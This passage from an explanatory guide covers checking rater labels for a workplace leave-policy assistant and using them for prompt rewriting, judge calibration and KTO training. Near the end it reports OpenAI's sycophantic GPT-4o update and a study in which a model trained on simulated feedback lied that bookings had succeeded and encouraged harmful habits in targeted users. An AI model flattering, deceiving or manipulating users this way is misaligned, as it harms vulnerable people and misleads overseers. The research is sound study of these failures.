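More labels don't solve this if nobody checks more answers. Suppose an LLM judge has the same h and f but labels 10,000 answers. The first term nearly disappears, but the standard error is still 4.4 points because h and f come from the same 100 checks. In a survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of that variance arises because the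 study that validated the test included only 32 uninfected people.

These intervals are only approximate. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the original Rogan-Gladen interval performs poorly because it assumes a bell curve. A *bootstrap*, which recalculates the estimate many times from randomly redrawn data, avoids that assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one when GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. Among 164 checked pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew the papers and both error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

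The team can also shorten the interval by choosing how many right and wrong answers to check, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. With the officer's numbers, the best ratio under the variance formula is about two right answers for every wrong one, while a random sample contains four. The team can add wrong answers that it already knows from elsewhere, as long as the officer labels them without knowing that they were already found to be wrong. It can't get them by checking more of the officer's Bads, because the officer has labelled every wrong answer in that group correctly, and f would look far too low.

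### When a new version changes the error rates

The correction assumes that h and f are the same in the session as in the checked answers. A new version of the assistant can break this assumption by writing more persuasively. Suppose it is still right 80% of the time and the officer still accepts 95% of its right answers, but now also accepts half of its wrong ones. The Good rate rises to 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50%, or 86%, with no gain in accuracy.

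Correcting with the old f of 30% doesn't help, because (0.86 − 0.30)/0.65 is also 86%. The team would report a 6-point improvement and say it had allowed for the rater's mistakes. If the new version were slightly worse, with 78% of its answers right, the same correction would still give 85%. The team can detect the problem only by estimating f again from the new version's answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with LLM judges. The judges marked answers to exam questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and the exam's answer key showed which marks were correct. On biology questions, one judge had an h − f of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the more accurate model look worse,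 with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the truth. In a simulation with a poor judge and a large gap between the models, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

The judges were more even on maths questions, so the problem doesn't always arise. But to know whether it does, a team has to check some answers from each version, which takes some of the labour a shared correction was meant to save.

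### Measuring agreement

A second rater is often easier to find than a correct answer for every question, so teams commonly report how well two raters agree. Kappa and a newer measure, *Gwet's AC1*, have the same form:

(A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of answers on which the raters gave the same label, and E is the agreement expected by chance. The two measures differ only in E:

- For kappa, E = g₁g₂ + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the two raters' Good rates.
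- For AC1, E = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two Good rates.

Suppose a second officer has the same h and f as the first, and their mistakes are independent. Both officers label 100 answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, then 100 from one that is right 97% of the time.

| | Assistant 80% right | Assistant 97% right |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark Good | 74 | 88 |
| Both mark Bad | 10 | 2 |
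| Agreement (A) | 84% | 90% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 70% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 30% | 13% |
| AC1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The officers are equally good at their job in both columns, yet kappa falls by more than half while AC1 rises. When nearly all labels are Good, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is so high that the officers can exceed it only slightly. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which one label makes up 95% of the total. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two raters who agree 90% of the time do worse than chance.

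Researchers therefore sometimes prefer AC1 when most labels are the same. For *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), three people judged whether chatbot replies expressed social bias. Most replies didn't, and the judges' AC1 was 0.76. But AC1 shares a weakness with the version of kappa in the Setswana study. Two people who click Good every time get a perfect 1. Their ordinary kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. It seems best to publish how many answers received each combination of labels, so that anyone can calculate either measure.

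### Why agreement isn't accuracy

The first officer in the example marked 6 wrong answers Good. If the second officer's mistakes are independent, the second will reject about 4 of them. The two officers disagree about 16 answers, and if someone looks up all 16 in the policy, about 2 in 100 labels will still be wrong.

A second officer's labels don't help if the same text misleads both, as it did the two hurried officers who judged answers by appearance. If both officers mislabel exactly the same 10 answers, kappa and AC1 are both 1, even though the second officer's labels reveal none of the errors.

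In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a real chatbot that explains a deferral policy to students. They agreed unanimously on 89.7% of 39 items when judging whether answers were grounded in the documents the bot had found, but on only 55.8% of 43 items when judging whether answers were correct. Kappa for correctness was 0.52, and a measure that gives partial credit for neighbouring scores on the 0–2 scale put agreement at 0.69. The researchers conclude that the human consensus is a stable reference for testing an LLM judge. That is fair for groundedness, but correctness matters more to a student, and the raters split on more than four in ten of those items. Even the unanimous scores would have needed a check against the policy itself, since all three raters could make the same mistake.

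### Asking the same rater twice

Testing whether people agree with their own earlier labels is easier than testing whether they agree with each other, because it needs no second person. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive, and then label the same texts again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished everything gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The most consistent person did so 81.5% of the time.

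Two different workers gave the same label 66.7% of the time, so a good part of the apparent disagreement between people also occurred within one person. However, the researchers studied only 16 people and deliberately chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. An officer who relabels answers about a leave limit with the policy open should match their own earlier labels much more than 74% of the time.

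Few researchers check whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported this in an archive of more than 80,000 on language technology. Many of the other papers had no annotators, but the number is still tiny. Of the 56 papers, most of those that gave enough detail had repeated the items in the same session, when people may remember their first label. Two tested longer gaps and found that consistency fell as the gap grew. For the leave assistant, a gap of a week or two between the two rounds of labelling seems sensible.

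Perfect consistency would not make the labels correct. An officer who wrongly remembers a limit of 10 days will approve the same wrong answer in March and in April. Tests of LLM judges show this clearly, since a program can repeat its scores far more exactly than a person can. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and on average it scored answers 23 points higher than the raters did.

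Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it better, either. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three language models judge whether summaries matched their source articles. Turning off the random variation in the models' outputs made each judge repeat its label every time, but it didn't improve agreement with human labels. Qwen 3's agreement was 79.2% without variation and averaged 79.4% for single runs with it. Taking the majority label from three runs with variation gave 80.6%, so some inconsistency was useful when the runs were combined.

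In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human annotators scored the sections of 50 research papers twice and were less consistent than a language model doing the same task. The researchers warn against concluding that the model was more accurate, because consistency measures only how stable a judgment is.

Low consistency is more informative than high consistency. Suppose the officer labels the same 20 answers twice, the policy hasn't changed, and each answer is either right or wrong. If the officer changes 6 labels, at least 6 of the 40 labels from the two rounds must be wrong. If the officer changes none, all 20 answers could still be labelled wrongly.

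### Identical answers and planted mistakes

A team can also save one answer under two version names and place the copies far apart in the file. If the officer marks one Good and the other Bad, the difference must come from the labelling. When two versions happen to give identical answers, the team can make the same check without adding a copy.

The team also plants mistakes to test whether the officer catches wrong answers. It takes a correct answer, changes the limit, and puts it among the saved answers. A limit of 10 days tests whether the officer checks the policy, while a limit of 500 days is so implausible that it tests only whether the officer is paying attention. A few planted mistakes are weak evidence that an officer is reliable, because one who catches 70% of wrong answers will catch five out of five about 17% of the time, and ten out of ten about 3% of the time.

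Planted answers work better in a later pass than in a live chat, where a false reply could send the conversation in the wrong direction. The team has to leave them out of the Good rate and delete them before anyone uses the file for training.

### Raters who sometimes guess

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, turn repeated labels into an estimate of how carefully someone works. Their model is about choosing the better of two answers, but the mathematics also works for Good/Bad labels. The annotator labels a share a of the items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. Even when careful, the annotator is sometimes torn and guesses on the second occasion, which happens with probability d. Two labels for the same item then agree with probability:

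1/2 + a(1 − d)/2

An annotator who is careful 90% of the time and never torn between the labels will repeat 95% of them when rating the same answers again. If the annotator is torn on 10% of answers (d = 0.1), the figure falls to 90.5%.

Labelling at random pulls the Good rate towards 50%. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the officer tosses a coin for a tenth of the answers but labels the others correctly, the Good rate is 77%. Officers probably don't label at random, though. An officer who was tired for a tenth of the answers and clicked Good on all of them would report 82%. Having the officer label the same answers twice would seldom reveal this, because the two labels would differ only when the answer was wrong and the officer was alert on just one of the two occasions.

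The model also can't separate carelessness from difficulty without outside information. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people repeated 74.4% of their labels on whether a post was offensive. With d at 0, the formula would mean that they guessed at random on about half the posts, although they all had perfect approval records on the recruitment site. They more likely read the posts and found many hard to judge, but the repeat rate alone is consistent with either explanation.

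Liu and colleagues developed the method because checking annotators against an expert can take many items. For three of four collections of paired answers, they calculated that an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell a fully careful annotator from a less careful one, even under ideal conditions. They point out that a company that could afford this could have its experts do the labelling instead.

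Most of those choices were close, so a careful annotator and a coin-tosser often gave similar labels. In the fourth collection, where the better answer was usually obvious, the expert needed far fewer items to tell them apart. The carry-over limit resembles the fourth collection. If an expert can say for certain which answers are right, someone who tosses a coin for a fifth of the labels will get a tenth of them wrong. That person has about a 1.5% chance of passing 40 expert checks without a mistake. An expert audit is therefore practical for the leave assistant.

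### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

If one officer approves a limit of 10 days and the other rejects it, one of them is wrong. But both may have good reasons if they disagree about whether an answer explains the approval process kindly enough for someone returning from sick leave. Counting that disagreement as an error would understate the officers' accuracy, and settling it by majority vote would hide that staff may be divided too.

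Some raters differ from each other in consistent ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. One chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often, and kappa between any two of them was only 0.31 to 0.41. Replacing one such rater with another between two versions would change the result even if the quality of the answers stayed the same.

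Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a sensible way to separate error from opinion using statistics alone, but their own experiment didn't support it. They suggested that raters who disagree with one another but are each consistent over time probably hold different views, whereas raters who are also inconsistent with themselves are probably facing an ambiguous item or not paying attention. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but the sorting didn't explain how much the crowdworkers had agreed. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task).

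Asking annotators for their reasons is a better way to separate errors from real differences of opinion. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. Later they judged whether their own explanations and those of the others made sense. An average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after annotators dropped the labels they no longer stood by, and 1.28 remained when the other annotators decided. Some of the original variety was therefore error, but some of it held up even after others had examined the reasons.

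Reasons are also useful when raters agree. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who had chosen the same label often gave different kinds of explanation. Two officers might both mark an answer Good, one because they checked the limit against the policy and the other only because the answer is easy to follow.

The two officers could each write a line explaining their label for each of their 16 disagreements, and a colleague could compare the explanations with the policy. If the policy settles 12 cases and the other 4 are about tone or how much detail an answer needs, the team corrects the 12 labels. Whoever is responsible for the assistant has to choose a rule for the other 4 cases. Until then, the team can report the Good rate with and without those 4.

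### A checking plan for a small team

Suppose the team consists of the officer, a colleague, and an expert who knows the leave policy thoroughly. After a session of 100 questions, they could run these checks on the saved answers:

| Check | What happens | Number of answers | Time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The colleague labels a random selection without seeing the officer's labels | 30 | 30 minutes | Mistakes that both people make |
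| Blind repeats | Two weeks later, the officer relabels a random selection mixed with other answers | 20 | 20 minutes | Mistakes the officer makes every time |
| Planted mistakes | The officer labels altered answers among the repeats | 10 | 10 minutes | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Expert audit | The expert checks answers against the policy, without a time limit and without seeing any labels | 40 random Goods and all 18 Bads | 3 hours | Mistakes in the expert's own reading |

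If time is short, the audit should come first, because only it measures whether ordinary answers are right. Overlap and repeats mainly help explain what the audit finds. If the officer and the colleague both approved the same wrong answers, the wording or an old memory probably misled them. If the officer's repeats are inconsistent, tiredness or vague criteria are more likely causes.

The audit has to include answers labelled Good as well as those labelled Bad. In the example, the officer wrongly rejected 4 right answers and wrongly approved 6 wrong ones. An expert who checks only the Bads will find only the 4 wrong rejections and raise the estimate from 82% to 86%, further from the true 80%. Software should randomly choose which Goods to check, since a person would tend to pick answers that already look doubtful.

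Suppose the expert finds 3 wrong answers among the 40 Goods and 4 right ones among the 18 Bads. Then 37/40 of the 82 Goods, or about 76, should be right. Adding the 4 from the Bads gives 80 right answers out of 100. This calculation doesn't use values of h and f from an earlier session, so a more persuasive version can't distort it in the way described above. But the expert has to count Goods and Bads separately. Pooling them would give 41 right answers out of 58, or 71%, which is too low because the audit includes all 18 Bads but only 40 of the 82 Goods.

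Only the 42 Good labels that the expert didn't check are still in doubt. The expert found 3 wrong answers among the other 40, so all 82 answers labelled Good could plausibly include between 3 and 13 wrong ones. That would put the number of right answers in the whole session between 73 and 83. After allowing for chance in which questions the officer asked, the assistant's accuracy on questions of this kind is roughly 71% to 89%. This range is wide for four hours' work, but narrower than the 66% to 94% estimated from old error rates.

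A smaller audit can still find a serious problem but can't rule one out. If 14% of all Goods are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include no wrong ones about one time in twenty. A team that audits 20 Goods after each session can combine the results until the assistant or the criteria change, and then has to start the count again.

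## What happens when the labels are used to improve the system

After the session, the engineers will want to use the officer's labels, comments and reference answers to improve the leave assistant. The assistant can then learn mistakes in the labels, which would otherwise only distort a measurement. This risk is smallest when someone reads each comment before changing anything, and largest when software trains a model on thousands of labels that nobody rechecks.

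### Rewriting the prompt

The mildest use of the labels is to change the prompt, the written instructions that the assistant receives with every question. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* describes a tool that did this automatically from a Datasets table. The user needed at least three rows containing answers, each with a rating or a grader's result. The tool drafted a new prompt from the Good/Bad ratings, written critiques and grader results. The user could then generate new answers, rate them and repeat. OpenAI scheduled the tool to close with the rest of Evals, but a team can do much the same by giving a language model the rated answers and asking it for a better prompt.

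OpenAI advised users to add detailed critiques to their ratings. If the officer marks the 10-day answer Bad and adds that the policy limit is 5, the optimizer might add an instruction to the prompt to check the current policy. It might instead add "the limit is 5 days", which corrects this answer but will be wrong once the policy changes.

An engineer can spot that problem because a prompt is ordinary text. OpenAI told users to review every new prompt for reasons like this, and warned that a new prompt could do worse than the old one on some inputs.

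Three rows are enough to run the tool but not to learn much about an assistant. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends starting with about 50 failed answers, describing each error in a few words, then grouping the descriptions. At 18 Bads per session, the officer would need three sessions to collect that many.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

Labels can also show whether an LLM judge is good enough to take over some of the rating. OpenAI recommends measuring two rates separately: the share of a subject expert's fails that the judge also fails, and the share of the expert's passes that it also passes. Overall accuracy can be high even when the judge is useless. If 95% of answers are passes, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate but never finds a failure.

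The guide divides the expert's labels into three parts. About 20% supply examples for the judge's prompt, and about 40% are for finding disagreements and improving the prompt. The team uses the last 40% only once, to measure the finished judge.

Splitting the officer's 18 Bads this way leaves only about 7 for the final test. If the judge catches 6 of them, its catch rate is 86%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97%. The team should therefore collect Bads from several sessions before trusting the judge.

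Another problem is that some of the officer's labels are wrong. In the earlier example, 4 of the 18 answers labelled Bad were right, and 6 of the 82 labelled Good were wrong. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore agree with only 14 of the 18 Bads (78%) and 76 of the 82 Goods (93%). An engineer who kept adjusting the judge's prompt to raise those figures would be making the judge copy the officer's errors. Before changing the judge, someone should check each disagreement against the policy and correct whichever label is wrong.

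### Training on written corrections

*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. If the examples are written corrections, the model learns to produce similar text for similar questions. The quality of the whole correction is therefore very important, including the parts the officer kept from the assistant's answer.

Xu and colleagues compared corrections with other kinds of feedback. They trained two Meta chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about 3 billion parameters, on feedback from the crowdworkers' conversations. Crowdworkers then had new conversations with each trained version, labelled every reply and rated each conversation out of 5.

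| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2: Good rate | BlenderBot 2: final rating | SeeKeR: Good rate | SeeKeR: final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Good/Bad labels | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Written replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Corrections to searches and use of sources | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
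| Good/Bad labels plus those corrections | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

The rows with labels show results for Director, which chooses each next word partly by how likely it is to belong to a Good reply. Director did slightly better than a method that used the labels to pick the best of several finished replies.

Correcting the chatbot's search, or showing it the passage it should have used, helped more than giving it a better final reply. The same is probably true of the leave assistant. If it keeps finding last year's policy, an engineer should replace that document before training the model to answer "5".

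Training on labels alone raised both Good rates, but the final ratings fell slightly, possibly by chance. So a model can get more Good labels without people liking the conversation any better. The crowdworkers also weren't checking accuracy when they chose Good, and Xu and colleagues found that even their best models still made factual errors and contradicted themselves.

These chatbots are very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. But the corrections seemed useful for other models too. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, reached a Good rate of 64.8% after training that included corrections collected with the small chatbots, compared with 43.0% for a general model of the same size that was given a few examples. BlenderBot 3 had also learned from other conversations, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the corrections.

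### Turning Bad answers into good ones

Few users of an ordinary product label answers, and even fewer write corrections. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* that users of BlenderBot 3 gave a thumbs up or down to only 5–6% of its messages. Their method, JUICER, is designed to fill in the missing feedback.

To imitate this shortage, the researchers took Xu and colleagues' training data and hid the labels and corrections for 80% of the replies. They kept the comments that crowdworkers had written after bad replies. This left 7,768 labelled replies, of which 1,376 had a written correction. JUICER then worked in four steps:

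1. It trained a classifier to predict whether a person would like a reply, and a corrector to rewrite bad replies.
2. The classifier labelled the remaining replies.
3. The corrector wrote 60 new versions of each bad reply, and the classifier picked the best. If it predicted that all 60 were bad, the software discarded them.
4. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the enlarged data.

They also dropped rewrites where the person's comment gave the corrector little information. "You are talking nonsense!" shows that a reply was bad but not what the chatbot should have said. Similarly, if an officer commented "wrong limit", a corrector would have to guess the right one.

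JUICER raised BlenderBot 2's Good rate from 33.2% to 41.9%, compared with 39.4% for training on the available corrections alone. Adding Director raised the rate to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% that Xu and colleagues reached with all the labels.

The classifier did much worse outside this dataset. When it could use the person's next message, its accuracy was about 95% on the crowdworkers' conversations, with good and bad replies given equal weight. On 923 replies from the public version of BlenderBot 3, its accuracy was only 60%, and guessing would give 50%. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the message after a bad reply always explained what was wrong. Ordinary users often change the subject or leave instead, so a team that copied this method would have to test its classifier on its own users' conversations.

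### Training directly on Good and Bad

Many training methods need pairs of answers, with one marked as better. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable, as a Good/Bad label does. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

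The method starts with a copy of the original model and keeps it fixed for comparison. For each rated answer, it calculates how much more likely the model in training is to write that answer than the original was:

r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

If the probability hasn't changed, r is 0. A positive r means that the answer has become more likely. The method then compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the original on average, and gives the answer a value:

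Good answer: v = λ_G × σ(β(r − z))

Bad answer: v = λ_B × σ(β(z − r))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_G for a Good answer and λ_B for a Bad one. This makes Good answers more likely and Bad ones less likely. The number β controls how quickly the value levels off. Subtracting z discourages crude changes, because z also rises when the model moves away from the original in general, which cancels the gain.

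The weights λ_G and λ_B set how much each Good and each Bad counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results when the total weight of the Goods was 1 to 1.5 times that of the Bads. With 82 Goods and 18 Bads, each Bad would then count about 3 to 4.6 times as much as a Good. At the upper end, the officer's 4 false Bads would together count as much as about 18 Goods, so a team that trains this way has a strong reason to check its Bads first.

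Because σ flattens, training has some protection against wrong labels. With β at 0.1, an answer whose r is 40 away from z has only about 7% of the influence of one at z. Suppose nine labels mark the 10-day answer Bad and one marks it Good. The nine Bads can make that answer so unlikely that training largely ignores the stray Good. But Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the method may ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

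The protection doesn't help if the officer always approves the 10-day answer. The two models are identical at the start of training, so r is 0 for every answer and a false Good has its full influence. No other labels contradict it, so its influence fades only after training has made the wrong answer much more likely.

In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of answers, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one set of school maths problems, a model scored 53.5% when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. KTO also beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and gave the remaining ones more weight.

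The researchers derived most of these labels from existing pairs of answers, treating the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable, rather than from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The results show that a model can learn well from two-way labels, but they don't show that busy users' clicks are good enough to learn from.

### Feedback hidden in ordinary chats

Users also react in words, for example by thanking the assistant or repeating a question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such reactions in two public chat collections, LMSYS and WildChat. The researchers read 109 conversations closely and found that more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

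Praise was a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly selected requests, and in LMSYS they were also worse written. Some users were trying to get around a model's safety rules and thanked it when it complied. Training that rewards every thank-you would also reward those answers.

The researchers then trained two small models with KTO on reactions that GPT-4o-mini had identified as positive or negative. The results were mixed. Mistral's score on a set of short questions rose from 3.09 to 5.08 after training on the WildChat reactions, but Vicuna's score on longer, harder tasks fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS reactions.

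Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions where users had complained, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained the small models on these answers. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored higher on the short questions when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints (6.86, up from 6.38) but lower on the harder tasks (23.4, down from 28.0). They conclude that such feedback is a noisy signal for training.

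Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback is useful but that LLM judges often miss the improvement. They had a model plant four kinds of mistake, such as a wrong name or a reversed condition, in strong answers to 500 difficult requests, producing 2,000 flawed answers. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it. The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 cases with real complaints.

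| Model revising the answer | Planted mistakes fixed without feedback | With feedback | Real complaints resolved without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

An LLM judge that had seen the feedback decided whether each revision solved the problem. The same judge model also compared revisions without seeing the feedback. Among the real complaints that Gemini 3 Flash resolved only with feedback, the judge preferred the successful revision 34% of the time in this second comparison. It often picked the unsuccessful revision or called a tie, apparently because it gave too much weight to style.

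The planted mistakes are better evidence than the real complaints. Human checks agreed well with the judge on whether a revision had fixed the planted mistakes (a kappa of 0.81), but poorly on whether it had fixed the real complaints (0.24). The researchers had also filtered the real complaints, since only about 48% seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was wrong.

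The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest because they tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested, without any training, whether a model can repair an answer when shown the complaint. Liu and colleagues tested whether models did better on new questions after training. A complaint can contain the fact that one answer needs and still be a bad lesson for answering other questions. Bias in the LLM judge, which also scored the models after training, could explain some of the disappointing scores, but not the praise for harmful answers.

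Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results are also a good reason to collect comments. In a smaller test, telling Qwen3-8B only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 49% to 60%, while explaining the fix raised it to 81%. Similarly, the comment "The policy says 5 days" is much more useful to the leave assistant than a thumbs down.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings contributing to a bad update involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

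OpenAI trains such models with several *reward signals*, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. This update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had chatted with it said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and didn't report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had to decide whether to act on the testers' unease or on the good results. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

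OpenAI also used thumbs ratings as one of the measures in its user trials. If a model learns to get more thumbs up by agreeing with people, a trial that counts thumbs up will show an improvement. The expert testers were useful because their judgment didn't depend on those ratings.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs signal, because several things had changed at once and the company published no results from training the model without that signal. OpenAI also called the account an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

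### Training against simulated users

Experiments can isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than a commercial release can. For ethical reasons, researchers can't easily train a model on vulnerable people's reactions to harmful advice, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used other language models to simulate users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They collected simulated ratings for a small Llama 3 model, trained it on them with KTO, and repeated the process.

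In one setting, a simulated user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. These users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show the problem.

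Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better. In the booking task, the trained model then stopped lying about successful bookings, but it more often steered users away from booking at all.

The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in real products. It does show that a model can learn to exploit a small group's ratings without anyone intending it.

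### Anonymous users and instructed raters

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous users, who are very different from the personnel officer. They rate only the answers they feel like rating, have no agreed criteria, may want something harmful, and can't be asked why they clicked. The officer labels every answer, has the policy and written criteria, and can explain a label to a colleague. Users' praise for harmful answers in LMSYS is therefore no reason to distrust the officer's judgement of an answer about a leave limit.

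Both groups tend to favour agreeable answers, and they can't judge what they can't see. If the leave assistant says it has submitted a leave request, the officer has to check the leave system before clicking Good. Otherwise, training on the label could reward a false claim, as it did with the simulated bookings.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually can't adapt its answer to a paid annotator, as it can to a user, because it has no information about who will judge the answer. They make an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as raters do in a live session. The officer's questions may be more precise than those of ordinary staff, or mention clause numbers. In principle, a model trained on many such sessions could learn to be careful with people who write like the officer and less careful with everyone else. To guard against this, the team can include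 real staff emails, in their original wording, among the questions it uses for training and testing.

### Keeping the test labels separate

A team shouldn't use the same labels to improve the assistant and to report how good it is, because the result will look too good even if every label is correct. Suppose engineers write ten prompts that each give the right answer 80% of the time, and test each on its own 50 questions. By chance, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average, but on new questions it will fall back to 80%.

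Fine-tuning makes this worse because the model can learn the answers to particular questions. After training on the correction "up to 5 days", the assistant may get the original carry-over question right and still answer 10 when a part-timer asks. Splitting the file at random doesn't solve this if similar carry-over questions end up in both halves. Keeping each conversation and topic in the same half is better. Xu and colleagues similarly tested their models on 114 tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

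New questions still don't reveal the rater's own mistakes. If the officer wrongly believes that unused leave is paid out in April, training on the officer's labels will favour answers that say so. The officer will then mark such answers Good in the next session too, and the Good rate will rise as the assistant gets worse. An expert audit of the test answers can catch the error.

The leave assistant's engineers could keep the 40 core questions for testing only and use the other 60 to rewrite the prompt, calibrate the judge or train the model. They shouldn't copy core questions or their reference answers into a prompt. When a core question reveals a fault, they should write new questions about the same fault and use those while fixing it.

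The core set will still gradually become a less reliable test, because the team keeps whichever version does best on it. Before a launch, the team should also ask the system perhaps 50 questions from recent staff emails that no engineer has seen. Each stored record should have a field that marks it as "test" or "training", so that someone who inherits the file a year later doesn't train the next assistant on the test records.
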